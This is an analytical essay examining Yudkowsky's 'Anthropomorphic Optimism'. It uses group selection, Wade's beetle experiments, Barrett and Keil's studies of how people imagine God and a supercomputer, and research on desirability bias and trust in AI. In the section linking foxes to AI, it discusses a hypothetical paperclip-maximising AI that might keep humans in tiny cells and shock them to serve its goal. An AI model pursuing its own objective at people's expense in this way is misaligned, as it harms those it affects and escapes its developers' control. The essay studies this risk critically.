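Yudkowsky's general argument against imitation is a map of possible minds, on which humans occupy a tiny circle. He remarks that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, because living things share ancestry and two AI programs need not. Evolution cannot easily alter a part once other parts depend on it. Many of the genes that lay out an embryo's body are the same in humans and fruit flies, and ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with usable energy, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria after two billion years. In another essay, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky compares "AI" to a word that covers everything in the world except ducks.

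Imagining yourself in another's place works when the other mind is similar to yours, but an AI could be anywhere in the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky concludes that the enormous size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

The difficulty is in the step from what an AI could be like to what it is likely to be like. Yudkowsky also notes in the 2006 draft that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would make a useful car. Toyota's engineers still make one every time. He uses the car to explain what an optimization process is, but it also shows that people can hit a tiny target in a vast space when they aim at it. His conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that the methods people use to build AI neither aim at humanlike motives nor produce them for some other reason. The premise may be true, but it is a claim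 about engineering, and counting possible minds can't establish it.

An AI can also be humanlike in some ways and not in others. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, a post on the Alignment Forum, first divides AI systems into those that work internally like humans and those that don't, then replaces this division with a spectrum and finally with a space of many dimensions. A system might use language much as we do but want very different things, so imagining yourself in its place would work for some questions and fail for others.

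Yudkowsky gives a more careful version in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. Among minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all of them do something has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. Having many chances to be false does not make a claim probably false. Rice's theorem, for example, holds for every program, however many there are. But the advice is sound for motives. It rules out claiming that every sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind or that none will be, and it does not address probabilities over mind design space. He says what matters is what happens as a result of a mind's particular makeup.

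The careful version fits more easily with work on how people think about animals. Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, argues that our unconscious interprets animals' behaviour the same way it interprets people's. He thinks this probably leads to many errors, but not always, and that we can't know when it does without testing. His argument lets us make guesses about animals as long as we check them.

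### What the cover can prove

Several readers of the March essay thought Yudkowsky had misread the picture. In their view, publishers put women in torn dresses on magazine covers because buyers liked to look at them, and this didn't require anyone to believe anything about aliens. A reader called Woozle, in notes on *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, imagined an alien that collected specimens of life on Earth and carried off a small tree, a sea-slug and a young woman. The illustrator would paint the scene with the woman because it would be the easiest to sell to an editor.

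The objection is a good one. Yudkowsky points out that the aliens never go after men in torn shirts, which he takes as a sign that the artists had human tastes in mind. But the publishers' commercial interest would produce the same pattern, so the covers don't show which explanation is right. The stories inside would be better evidence if they described the insect as desiring the woman, but Yudkowsky doesn't cite any. His aside about the comic novel *Illegal Aliens* rather supports the objection. Humans in the novel land on a planet of intelligent insects and see a film advertisement in which a human carries off a bug in a chiffon dress. The joke works because we understand at once that the insects' advertisers are appealing to insects.

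None of this affects the logical point. One conceivable alien with different tastes is enough to show that "she is attractive to me" does not entail "she is attractive to it", whether or not any artist ever thought otherwise. But an invented case can't show how often people make this mistake, or that a particular forecast about AI is wrong.

The example is also persuasive partly because of the alien Yudkowsky chose. It is an insect with a separate evolutionary history, so we know from the start that the human guess about it is absurd. A dog owner who assumes that her dog wants company because she would want it is using the same method, and she is usually right, since dogs are social animals that people have bred for thousands of years to live with us. These examples don't show whether an AI will be more like the insect or the dog.

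Yudkowsky also invented the illustrator's reply, along with the rest of the conversation and the character Fred. The exchange makes a bad argument easy to recognise, but it is not evidence that real people who expect a friendly AI argue like that when corrected.

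## A historical case: biologists who expected predators to limit their breeding

Yudkowsky made up the illustrator who defends the alien on the magazine cover, but "Anthropomorphic Optimism" describes a real case in which both the prediction and the outcome are on record. Before 1966, a group of biologists expected predators to limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. They published the idea, and other biologists compared it with what predators do. A decade later, Michael Wade bred beetles in a laboratory, repeatedly choosing the smallest populations.

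### What the biologists claimed

Yudkowsky explains the idea with foxes and rabbits. If foxes breed as fast as they can, they may eat the rabbits faster than the rabbits can replace themselves, and then starve. In an earlier essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, he names Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton among those who thought predators avoid this by having fewer young than they could. He says there that the dispute wasn't about foxes, and that he has forgotten which species it was about.

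In 1962 Wynne-Edwards set out a theory of how this could happen, which he was still defending in 1986. According to Sterelny's *Return of the group*, he argued that many species have social habits that stop a group from using up its food. He thought birds hold territories mainly to limit how many of them live in an area, and he explained dominance hierarchies and communal breeding in a similar way. Populations without such habits would tend to destroy their food supply and die out. Biologists call this process group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it outlast or outgrow groups that don't.

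The biologist George Williams, whose 1966 criticisms did much to discredit the theory, accepted part of its logic. *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* quotes him agreeing that only selection between groups could produce adaptations for the good of a group, and that selection within each group would work against them. So the two sides disagreed mainly about which force was stronger, a question that arithmetic and observation can help answer.

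### Why restraint usually loses

Suppose half the foxes in a valley carry a gene for restrained breeding, and these foxes leave half as many cubs as the others. If cubs take after their parents, the ratio of restrained to ordinary foxes halves each generation. The restrained share of the population falls from 50% to 33%, then to 20% and 11%. After ten generations, about one fox in a thousand is restrained.

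If p is the share of restrained foxes, and s is the fraction of their offspring that restraint costs them, their share in the next generation is

p(1 − s) / (1 − sp)

The decline is slower if restraint reduces a fox's offspring by only 3%, but the ratio of restrained to ordinary foxes still halves about every 23 generations. Restrained foxes gain no advantage from the rabbits they leave alone, because ordinary foxes and their more numerous cubs eat those rabbits too.

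Group selectionists answered by supposing that the species was divided into separate groups. For example, two islands might each have 100 foxes. A restrained fox leaves one cub, and an ordinary fox leaves two. Most foxes on the first island are restrained, and most on the second are ordinary. The cubs on the second island run out of rabbits, and nine in ten starve.

| | Restrained foxes before | Restrained foxes after |
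|---|---|---|
| First island | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| Second island | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 82 of 138 (59%) |

The share of restrained foxes falls on each island but rises overall, because the foxes survived on the island with more restrained ones. So the theory isn't absurd. But if the first island is then left undisturbed, its share of restrained foxes will fall to 50% and then 33%. Restraint can last only if groups keep crashing, survivors keep resettling the empty places, and the groups continue to differ in how many restrained foxes they contain.

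Yudkowsky gives the general condition as

C / B < F_ST

Here C is the fitness a fox loses by practising restraint, B is the fitness gained by the foxes that benefit, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbouring foxes. A gene for restraint spreads only if the foxes it helps tend to carry it too. If F_ST is 0.05, B must be more than 20 times C. The same logic applies to cannibalism in Indian meal moths, whose larvae evolved to eat each other less in places where they couldn't spread far and so presumably lived among relatives.

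The conditions for altruism to survive can be very strict. In one simulation that Yudkowsky describes, altruism reduces an animal's offspring by 3%, and an all-altruist group does twice as well as an all-selfish one. Each group has 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish animals coexist. If the groups have 50 members instead, or if altruism reduces offspring by 6%, the selfish animals take over completely. When the reduction is above 10%, he says, altruism can survive only in groups of about five.

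Many animals breed slowly. Elephants and lions, for example, have few young at a time compared with frogs, and a reader of the earlier essay suggested that the biologists might have started from this observation. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a parent can often leave more surviving young by producing four large eggs instead of eight small ones, which benefits the parent whatever the effect on the group. In his account, the decisive evidence against the group selectionists was that predators didn't limit their breeding, and that predator and prey populations crash all the time.

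### The options a brain leaves out

Yudkowsky's explanation of why capable biologists expected the losing strategy starts with how people solve their own problems. If a tribe knows food will soon be short, somebody may propose that each couple have only one child until the shortage is over. Nobody proposes hopping everywhere on one leg, or that couples have as many children as they can and then eat one another's, starting with the girls.

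A brain can't examine every conceivable plan, so it goes almost directly to plans its owner would like. This works well for the tribe, since the brain would have rejected the plans it misses anyway. But a biologist who uses the same search to predict evolution may never consider the outcome that evolution would produce.

Yudkowsky does not say where hopping would come on either list, but it is easy enough to place.

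| Option | A human tribe | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Have fewer young | First, because it eases the shortage and kills nobody | Second, because carriers leave fewer offspring |
| Eat other parents' young | Third, because it is horrifying | First, because it provides food and removes rivals |
| Hop everywhere on one leg | Second, because it is useless but kills nobody | Third, because a hopping fox catches almost nothing |

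Both columns list the same options, ranked by different standards. "First" in the last column means only that the genes responsible would spread fastest. Natural selection has no wishes and doesn't work through options in order. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, and Yudkowsky guesses that restraint and cannibalism would be about equally simple as mutations. The sorting happens afterwards, when some animals leave more descendants than others. By contrast, a person's brain has usually done much of its sorting before the person is aware of any options, so the biologist doesn't notice that she has left something out.

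One reader of the 2008 essay doubted that people fail to think of terrible plans, and mentioned *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's satire about eating the children of the poor. The reader argued that we often think of such plans and immediately dismiss them. If so, the sorting happens a little later than Yudkowsky says, but the forecast would still go wrong because the biologist would have dismissed cannibalism for being bad by human standards.

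### What Wade's beetles did

The surprising result in Yudkowsky's story comes from an experiment on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, reported in Wade (1976), *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*. Every 37 days, Wade chose which populations would found new ones, favouring those with many adults in one treatment and those with few in another. A control series showed the effect of selection among individuals alone. After nine rounds, populations averaged 178 adults in the first treatment and 20 in the second, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

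Yudkowsky writes that the adult beetles in the small populations had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding. The book edition, which Read the Sequences reproduces, cites Wade's 1976 paper for this claim. Goldsby and colleagues also report that cannibalism was higher when Wade selected for small populations.

Wade's own account gives several causes. Taken together, the populations he had selected for smallness did at least as well as the controls on every measured trait that should affect population size, including cannibalism, yet they had far fewer adults. Wade called this unexpected and explained it by examining the populations separately. Some ate more of their young than the controls did, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Five of the nine traits varied significantly among the small populations, and Wade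 concluded that there are many ways to achieve a low population size.

Cannibalism was one result among several. Another was lower fertility, which is close to what the group selectionists had imagined. The detail about female larvae is also doubtful. Readers who later checked Wade's table of traits found nothing about it. Cannibalism aimed at females should also have affected the sex ratio, which apparently didn't differ significantly among the small populations.

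This doesn't make the theory about foxes right, because Wade selected populations for being small, however they managed it, and nobody does that to foxes on an island. Yudkowsky's main point also holds, since cannibalism did evolve in some populations and the biologists had not predicted it. But he was too confident when he wrote that selecting for small populations would "of course" favour beetles that ate other beetles' young. Someone who had thought about the problem neutrally in advance would have listed several possible outcomes, including lower fertility. A reader complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky was predicting the theory's downfall after the fact, which seems a fair complaint, at least about the beetles.

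Wade's results are also odd evidence against group selection, because selection between groups worked very well in his laboratory. Most later experiments had similar results. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every one. The abstract of *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) makes a similar claim for plants, insects and birds, and adds that group selection was often as strong as individual selection.

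More recently, César Marín, Wade and others searched the literature from 1900 to 2024 and found 280 studies with direct evidence of selection at more than one level, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026). They counted only studies that found such selection and acknowledge that negative results may have gone unpublished, so we can't tell from the total how often this selection matters in nature. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky accepted that group selection had returned in a different form. He was attacking the older claim that it would routinely make animals sacrifice their own offspring.

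### From a wish to an argument

The search explains how a biologist might think of restraint first. If she then said openly that evolution would limit breeding because she would do so if she were designing predators, anyone could spot the mistake. Yudkowsky then explains why we rarely hear it put so plainly. He says that if you tell such a person that evolution doesn't work like her, she will keep her conclusion and look for a reason why evolution, by its own standard of leaving more descendants, should do what she would have done.

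On this account, the biologists began with a picture of nature in harmony, looked for a mechanism that would produce it, and stopped looking once they found group selection. Because they already knew what they wanted group selection to produce, they didn't ask what else it might produce.

Yudkowsky traces the habit to politics among our ancestors. People who could persuade the tribe that its interests required a rival's death did better than people who just said they wanted him dead. He adds that we argue more persuasively for what we sincerely believe, so we evolved to believe that other people's goals support our own plans. A reader objected that most people detect lies at about the rate of chance, in which case sincerity would bring little advantage. Yudkowsky cites no study for his explanation, but the rest of his argument doesn't need it, because people could be prone to rationalise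 for some other reason.

He then extends the argument from biology to optimism in general, by which he means predicting an outcome that ranks high by one's own preferences. The optimist's reasons matter less than she thinks, because what happens in nature does not depend on how she ranks the outcomes. The biologist therefore makes the same error as the optimist, although the biologist may not know that she had any preference about foxes.

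He was guessing that the biologists' wishes came first. In a follow-up post that week he admitted, "It's not like I knew the original group selectionists." He was relying on similar mistakes that he had made as a teenager and had since watched other people make. That is a reasonable basis for a guess, but Wynne-Edwards's theory would look much the same if he had started from the way birds defend their territories, wondered what the habit was for, and reached a wrong answer. The failure of Wynne-Edwards's prediction doesn't show whether his wishes caused the mistake.

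### From foxes to AI

The essay is implicitly about Unfriendly AI. It compares an AI to natural selection, because each brings about outcomes by a standard that needn't be ours. Kindness to people corresponds to restraint in foxes, and the optimist's argument that an AI would find kindness useful corresponds to the biologists' appeal to group selection.

In his follow-up post, he says people had told him that even an AI devoted to making paperclips would keep humans around, because diversity is good for creativity and humans would offer a different point of view. He replies that even if this were true, the AI might keep them in tiny cells and give them electric shocks whenever they ran short of ideas, or keep just twenty people and randomly alter their brains. Someone who wants humanity to live comfortably will stop searching when she finds one argument for keeping people alive, but the AI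 would keep looking for ways to make more paperclips with the same resources.

He also expresses the difficulty as a probability. If it takes ten bits of information to specify a nice result, meaning ten yes-or-no choices that must all come out right, then a process with no connection to niceness has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it. Each further requirement, such as decent living conditions, makes the chance smaller. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the process has no connection to niceness. If developers can get nine of the ten choices right and only the last is left to chance, the probability of a nice result is one half.

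The comparison between foxes and AI is weakest on control. People design AI systems, test them, and change the ones they don't like, whereas nobody designed natural selection or could adjust it when foxes bred too fast. In a comment on the follow-up post, a reader told Yudkowsky that he needed an argument for why AI in particular would be so unlike us, since it has human makers. Yudkowsky asked which AI the reader meant, and wrote that a Friendly AI would have goals like ours because people had succeeded in shaping it. His rule against starting from what you want applies when you don't control the outcome, and he allowed that in intermediate cases you have some control.

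That reply narrows the diagnosis considerably. The diagnosis still applies to someone who expects any clever machine to turn out kind, regardless of who builds it or how. It applies much less clearly to a developer who selects systems by their behaviour, because her case depends on how good her control is.

Wade's beetles are a better model of her position than foxes are, because a person was doing the selecting. He got the small populations he selected for, and in some of them he also got cannibalism. But selection by people can also produce more kindness than they directly selected for. From the 1990s, William Muir of Purdue University bred egg-laying hens by picking the most productive cages instead of the most productive birds. Indiana University reports that deaths from aggressive pecking fell from 68% in early generations to under 9% by the sixth, and egg production more than doubled.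 Someone who had predicted gentler hens would have been right, and she could have based the prediction on the fact that dead hens lay no eggs, not on her liking for gentle hens.

In a discussion under the follow-up post, one reader was puzzled that companies that pursue only profit produce so much that people like, and compared this to ten competing paperclip-makers building a utopia. The reader suggested that customers' wishes must enter the system through demand, and Yudkowsky agreed that this had something to do with why the market builds houses with air conditioning instead of tiny cells. So he accepts that an indifferent process can serve human preferences if something connects the two. The biologists could not point to such a connection, and an AI optimist needs to identify one.

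There are two smaller differences. Natural selection can't understand arguments, whereas an AI might understand one fully, though it wouldn't necessarily act on it. We also know what natural selection favors, so a few lines of arithmetic can show what happens to foxes that limit their breeding. Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI without knowing its goal, and a pessimist who assumes a goal is guessing too.

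### Does it matter where a belief came from?

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of its origin. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky grants that an idea from an unreliable source can still be true, and that in principle people should be able to weigh the evidence for it and reject it if necessary. But he argues that the group selectionists were doomed in practice, because their conclusion came from their sense of beauty, nature's outcome came from natural selection, and there was no reason for the two to agree.

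This answer is best understood as removing a reason for a prediction. If a friend tells you it's four o'clock and you discover that she was looking at a stopped clock, you lose your reason for thinking it's four, though it still might be. Similarly, someone who learns that her confidence in a kind AI came from imagining what she would do herself should give up that confidence. She shouldn't conclude that the AI will be cruel, or even that it probably won't be kind, until she knows something else about it.

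If she has another reason, the diagnosis does not address it. The group selectionists had one, and biologists refuted it by calculating how strong group selection would have to be and by observing real predators. They could have done both without knowing anything about Wynne-Edwards's feelings. Yudkowsky's claim that the rationalisations hardly matter goes too far here, because a reason should be judged the same way whether or not the person giving it is engaged in wishful thinking.

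One reader defended working backwards from a conclusion, since mathematicians often feel that a result is true and then look for a proof. Another replied that a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true. With arguments about the world, though, you can build a convincing case for something false by leaving out the evidence against it. This is a good defence of Yudkowsky's suspicion, but it suggests that looking for what was left out is more useful than ignoring the argument. The biologists, for example, could have asked how else a population might stay small.

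In his follow-up post, Yudkowsky goes further and recommends trying not to let anthropomorphism suggest ideas at all, because people tend to look for support for an idea once they have it and are slower to give it up than they expect. This is hard to reconcile with Jaynes's defence of imagination, in which a scientist may get a hypothesis from anywhere as long as she then tests it. Yudkowsky's rule makes most sense where no test is available yet, as he thought was true of powerful AI. But people who follow it will miss the cases where a humanlike guess is correct.

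The prediction that people will rationalise creates another difficulty, because either response to a challenge seems to support Yudkowsky's theory. If an optimist drops her view, she seems to admit that she was projecting. If she defends it with reasons, she does what he predicted. But a defence is evidence of rationalisation only if it is more likely to come from someone who is rationalising than from someone who isn't. Suppose that 90% of people who are projecting would offer a reason when challenged, and that everyone with good evidence would. Then hearing a reason should make you slightly less sure that the speaker is projecting. You have to examine how good the reason is.

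The reader who pointed out that hungry peoples have often enslaved their neighbours thought Yudkowsky had made the same mistake as the biologists. This reader guessed that Yudkowsky was a good man who assumed other people would look for a fair solution, and concluded that he had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings". Yudkowsky replied in part that anthropomorphism can just as easily be "1st-World-o-morphism and usually is". That is a reasonable correction, but it implies that the tribe in his example consists of people like his readers, and that someone from a harsher society might have predicted the beetles' cannibalism without knowing any more biology.

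In the comments on the follow-up post, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had wanted AI to be powerful when he was working out how powerful it would be, and whether he wanted this so that AI could stop death. He said yes to both. Another reader asked whether he was allowing for how those hopes affected which ideas came to his mind. The answer was that you can't reason from "I wish fast takeoff to be possible" (a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities) to the conclusion that it is impossible. The reply was that the wish can still be a reason to be less impressed by how many supporting arguments you have thought of.

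## Experiments on how people imagine other minds

Psychologists can test how people imagine other minds by asking two groups the same question and varying only what each group knows about a mind or hopes will happen. Nobody can now test whether Wynne-Edwards wished for harmony in nature before he argued for it. The mind projection fallacy explains optimism about AI motives only if people fill in an unfamiliar mind from their own and the result is kinder than the evidence warrants. The experiments support these two claims to different degrees.

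Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter relies on Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), a study of how university students think about God, for evidence that people imagine other minds this way.

### God and the noisy jet

Justin Barrett and Frank Keil suspected that people have one idea of God for discussing theology and another for following a story. They asked 18 students to complete a questionnaire based on their own concept of God, assuming that God exists. Seventeen agreed that God knows everything and can do several mental activities at once. None of the 16 who answered a question about location said that God is in one place at a time.

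The same students listened to eight short stories on tape. In one, a boy swimming alone gets his leg caught between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but soon pushes one of the rocks, and the boy gets free. After each story the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to mark whether the story had included each one. Across the eight stories, 44 statements concerned plain facts, such as whether the boy was alone. Another 22 gave God a human limitation that the story hadn't mentioned, for example that God had just finished answering the other prayer when he helped the boy. The students were right about 86% of the plain facts and only 39% of the statements about God.

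Barrett and Keil had 13 new students retell the stories and report no questionnaire for them, although Yudkowsky writes that the same people also did the retelling. Half of the 52 retellings added a human limitation, and 12 of the 13 students added one at least once. In one story, a jet lands so loudly that two birds can't hear each other, and a student wrote that God couldn't hear the birds either.

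The stories partly caused this result. In the story about the jet, God listens to it until it turns off its engines, which suggests that God attends to one sound at a time. To check how much the wording mattered, Barrett and Keil told 15 other students the same stories with a supercomputer called Uncomp in God's place.

### Uncomp

In one experiment, students twice heard a description of Uncomp, a fictional computer from the year 4093. Microscopic disks covering every square centimetre of the earth let it read minds and move objects without touching them. It has no central processor or particular location, and it does many things in many places at once. The students then took a seven-question quiz on the description and made only one mistake as a group.

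They then got 49% of the statements about Uncomp right, compared with 39% for God, although they did slightly worse than the God group on plain facts. Some remembered Uncomp moving, even though they had been told that the disks don't move. Yudkowsky concludes that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as humanlike, though less so than they do God.

The students may have pictured a person, but they may also have lost track of a strange machine and guessed, which would produce about half right answers on yes-or-no questions. Barrett and Keil thought that Uncomp was probably too new and complicated for most of the students to apply its description to the stories, and that they may have fallen back on something humanlike because it was easier to think about.

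The stories also can't show whether people expect a machine to be kind, because the description already presents it as benevolent. The United Nations built Uncomp "to help keep peace and do good in the world" and gave it a program for ethics and another for emotions. In one story it helps a UN delegate with a crossword. The statements Barrett and Keil scored concerned things like location, attention and hearing. Someone who imagines that a computer must finish one task before starting another has made an error about its abilities, and could make the same error about a malevolent computer.

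Yudkowsky's chapter also leaves out Barrett and Keil's next study, which is more encouraging. They gave 81 students printed copies of the stories and as much time as they liked. Some read about God and some about Superman. Others read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings with godlike powers, and could look back at a description of those powers. The scores below are accuracy on statements about the character, adjusted for each reader's accuracy on plain facts.

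| Main character | What readers did first | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mog, Beebo and Swek | Read a description of their powers | 93% |
| God | Rated God's powers in a questionnaire | 77% |
| God | Nothing | 62% |
| God | Heard that they should think of God as radically different from a human | 56% |
| Superman | Nothing | 46% |

Readers who had a specific description to hand made hardly any of these mistakes. A general instruction to think of God as very different from a human made no detectable difference. Barrett and Keil warn that this was a slow task and that people might not do as well in ordinary conversation. But people who publish forecasts about AI have had time to think, so the slow task is closer to their situation than the tape. Its results suggest that telling them not to anthropomorphise will achieve little, while a concrete account of how a system works might help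 a lot.

People are also selective about which human features they attribute to other minds. In *Attributes of God* (2016), an article in *Cognitive Science*, participants gave God human psychological properties more often than bodily ones. If people treat computers similarly, someone could remember that an AI has no body and still assume it has a human mind.

### Does a humanlike machine seem kind?

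Chatbots let researchers study machines that people actually talk to. *The Embodied Hijack*, a review of this research, cites evidence that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they admit don't have them, especially if the system produces language. Barrett and Keil found the same gap between what people say they believe and what they assume in practice. But the mind projection fallacy can explain optimism about AI motives only if the goals people ascribe are good ones.

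*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) examined users' trust in an AI assistant built into an online platform. It distinguished trust in the assistant's ability, its integrity and its benevolence, meaning whether it seemed to have the user's interests in mind. People who thought the assistant intelligent were more likely to trust its ability (standardised coefficient 0.65) and its benevolence (0.36). Seeing the assistant as personlike was also associated with trust in its benevolence, even after controlling for perceived intelligence.

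This is roughly what an optimist who projects would say, but it is only an association. An assistant may seem more like a person because it seems to care about you. It may also be designed to be helpful, in which case users who credit it with good intentions towards them have noticed a real feature of the product.

Experiments that vary how the machine is described give less comforting results. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four of them, with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In some versions Corion was autonomous, and when a cool breeze entered the room, it turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. In others it was sentient, and the breeze gave it intense pleasure. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed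 it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and answered questions about Corion and about AI in general.

In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous increased how much mind people saw in it by about one and a half standard deviations. It also made people more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect, and raised their agreement that AI may harm people by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This effect on fear appeared in all the experiments that varied autonomy, but it was small, and in the largest experiment it accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. Sentience increased fear in one experiment and had no effect on it in two later ones.

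Even the fear may not be projection. An assistant that drops its work to pursue a new interest is less predictable than one that can't, so a sensible person could worry about it without imagining human malice. The questions were also about harm from AI in general, which would presumably include unemployment or bad decisions, rather than about what Corion wanted.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI that helps people make decisions, also linked humanlikeness to worry. People who saw the system as more humanlike tended to think it riskier, though humanlikeness made less difference to those who trusted its competence. This suggests that people who see a machine as a person may imagine a good person or a bad one, depending partly on what else they believe about the machine.

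A chatbot's manner doesn't reliably determine what people think of it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) compared chatbots with more and less humanlike designs. Users rated the most humanlike version as more "humanlike" but no more intelligent, competent or conscious, and the effects on trust varied between cultures. In *CompanionSim* (2026), users found chatbots that behaved like companions slightly less likable than others and trusted their competence slightly less. Claims about having a relationship with the user had the most consistent negative effect.

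Games test expectations of motives more directly, because a player who expects kindness can act on it. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. In the early rounds, they cooperated less with an opponent they believed to be a rule-based AI than with one they believed to be a language model. One participant gave a clear example of using one's own mind to predict another's, telling interviewers that the opponent was "just as likely as I am" to cooperate, since both of them wanted to win money. But this participant believed the opponent was human, and the method is reasonable in that case.

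*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) examines something closer to the error that Yudkowsky describes. Its players each chose a number, and the winner was whoever came closest to a set fraction of the average. If everyone reasons far enough, everyone chooses zero. Some people who chose zero against language models said they expected the models to do the same. Six of them thought the models would reason their way to zero, while four expected the models to cooperate, although cooperation benefits nobody in this game. Three of those four had high reasoning ability. Four people are too few to generalise from, but they show that someone can be good at strategic reasoning and still attribute pointless goodwill to a machine.

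### Do people predict what they want?

People's wishes might still lead them to choose the kinder of two guesses, as "Anthropomorphic Optimism" supposes. Psychologists call this kind of influence desirability bias, and it is surprisingly hard to demonstrate.

Supporters of a candidate or a team usually expect their side to win. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that this doesn't show that voters expected a candidate to win because they wanted him to. They may have heard things about him that made them both like him and expect him to win, or they may have started supporting him because he seemed likely to win. Similarly, an AI researcher who has seen encouraging results may be both hopeful and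 keen to build, without either attitude having caused the other.

Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only experiments in which researchers had varied which outcome people wanted, and found 17 reports. In a typical experiment from 1951, children drew from a pack of cards after learning what share had pictures. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point.

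Adults showed the same effect, but less strongly. Across 12 samples of adults playing games of chance, the odds that a person would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. If half of a group would otherwise predict a marked card, wanting it would raise the share to about 69%. But when researchers asked people to estimate how likely the outcome was, instead of to predict it, the average effect across nine samples was only 0.01 standard deviations.

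Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people can work out a probability from the cards in the pack, but someone who must predict which of two equally likely cards will be drawn has little else to go on, so her preference breaks the tie. In 1954 the psychologist Julian Rotter suggested, more sceptically, that wanting an outcome might make people say they expect it without making them believe it.

Outside games of chance, the evidence consists of a few experiments with events such as darts matches and quizzes. The average effect on judgments of likelihood was 0.20 standard deviations. If people's estimates typically differ from the mean estimate by 15 percentage points, that is a shift of three points. The true effect may well be smaller, since two experiments that found no effect didn't report enough detail to be included in the average.

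Results varied widely around the average. In one experiment, participants stood to win $15 if a particular contestant did better at estimating numbers of dots. They were no more optimistic than other participants until they learned that the contestant had won the first of ten trials, and then they gave that win too much weight. In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, people forecast how their teammate would do against an opponent on various trivia topics, with money at stake. They were too optimistic about easy topics and too pessimistic about hard ones.

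Perhaps a participant who knew little about a topic like baroque music assumed her teammate would know little about it too. If so, she was again using her own mind as a guide to someone else's, and forgot that the opponent faced the same questions. Whatever the explanation, about half the time wanting an outcome made these people pessimistic.

Massey et al. (2011) later found a more persistent effect among sports fans, though they call the direct influence of preferences on beliefs somewhat controversial. They followed fans' predictions through a season. Despite incentives to be accurate and plenty of feedback, the fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. Experience can teach people to tell strong teams from weak ones without reducing their optimism, because it also gives them reasons for the forecast they prefer.

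Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people restrain their wishes when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong. But they find compelling evidence that wishes distort judgments nobody will check, such as how convincing an argument is. A prediction about a machine that may not exist for decades is closer to the second kind. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of the arguments people find for conclusions they already like, though the same suspicion applies to any conclusion someone is attached to, including a pessimistic one.

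The other feature is control over the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl excluded cases in which people had it, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and can reasonably raise her forecast. An AI developer is partly in the same position. She may overestimate her influence, but her hopes can affect what she builds, so the experiments on the desirability bias don't cover her.

### Students, fans and AI researchers

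None of these experiments measured the beliefs of AI researchers, who were among the people whose optimism Yudkowsky was trying to explain. Barrett and Keil tested university students. In the experiments about Corion, between 12% and 24% of participants said they worked with AI, which could mean only that they used it at the office.

There is a little evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from the mind projection fallacy. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, reports a study in which most US participants attributed at least some consciousness to language models, and those more familiar with AI did so more. It also describes the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, which Google and the scientific community rejected. But someone who is wrong about whether a system has feelings may still be right about its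 goals, and the engineer is only one case.

The experiments make it plausible that some hopeful forecasts about AI began as projection, particularly when people with no specific account of a system flatly stated that it would be friendly. They are much weaker evidence that projection usually produces hope, since a machine with a mind of its own also frightens people. They give no estimate of how many AI optimists were projecting.

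Researchers could test for projection directly by writing down what they would do with an AI's abilities and then forecasting what a particular system will do in the same situation. If their mistakes leaned towards their own answers, they would be projecting. If the forecasts were accurate, it would hardly matter how the researchers made them. To judge the forecasts, someone would first have to find out how such systems behave.

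## What trained AI systems show about humanlike motives

"Anthropomorphic Optimism" assumes that an AI is too unlike a brain for human intuition to be any guide to it. This was hard to check in 2008 because nobody had a capable AI to examine. Researchers can now train one, predict its behaviour by thinking about people, and see whether the prediction is correct.

### How a language model is made

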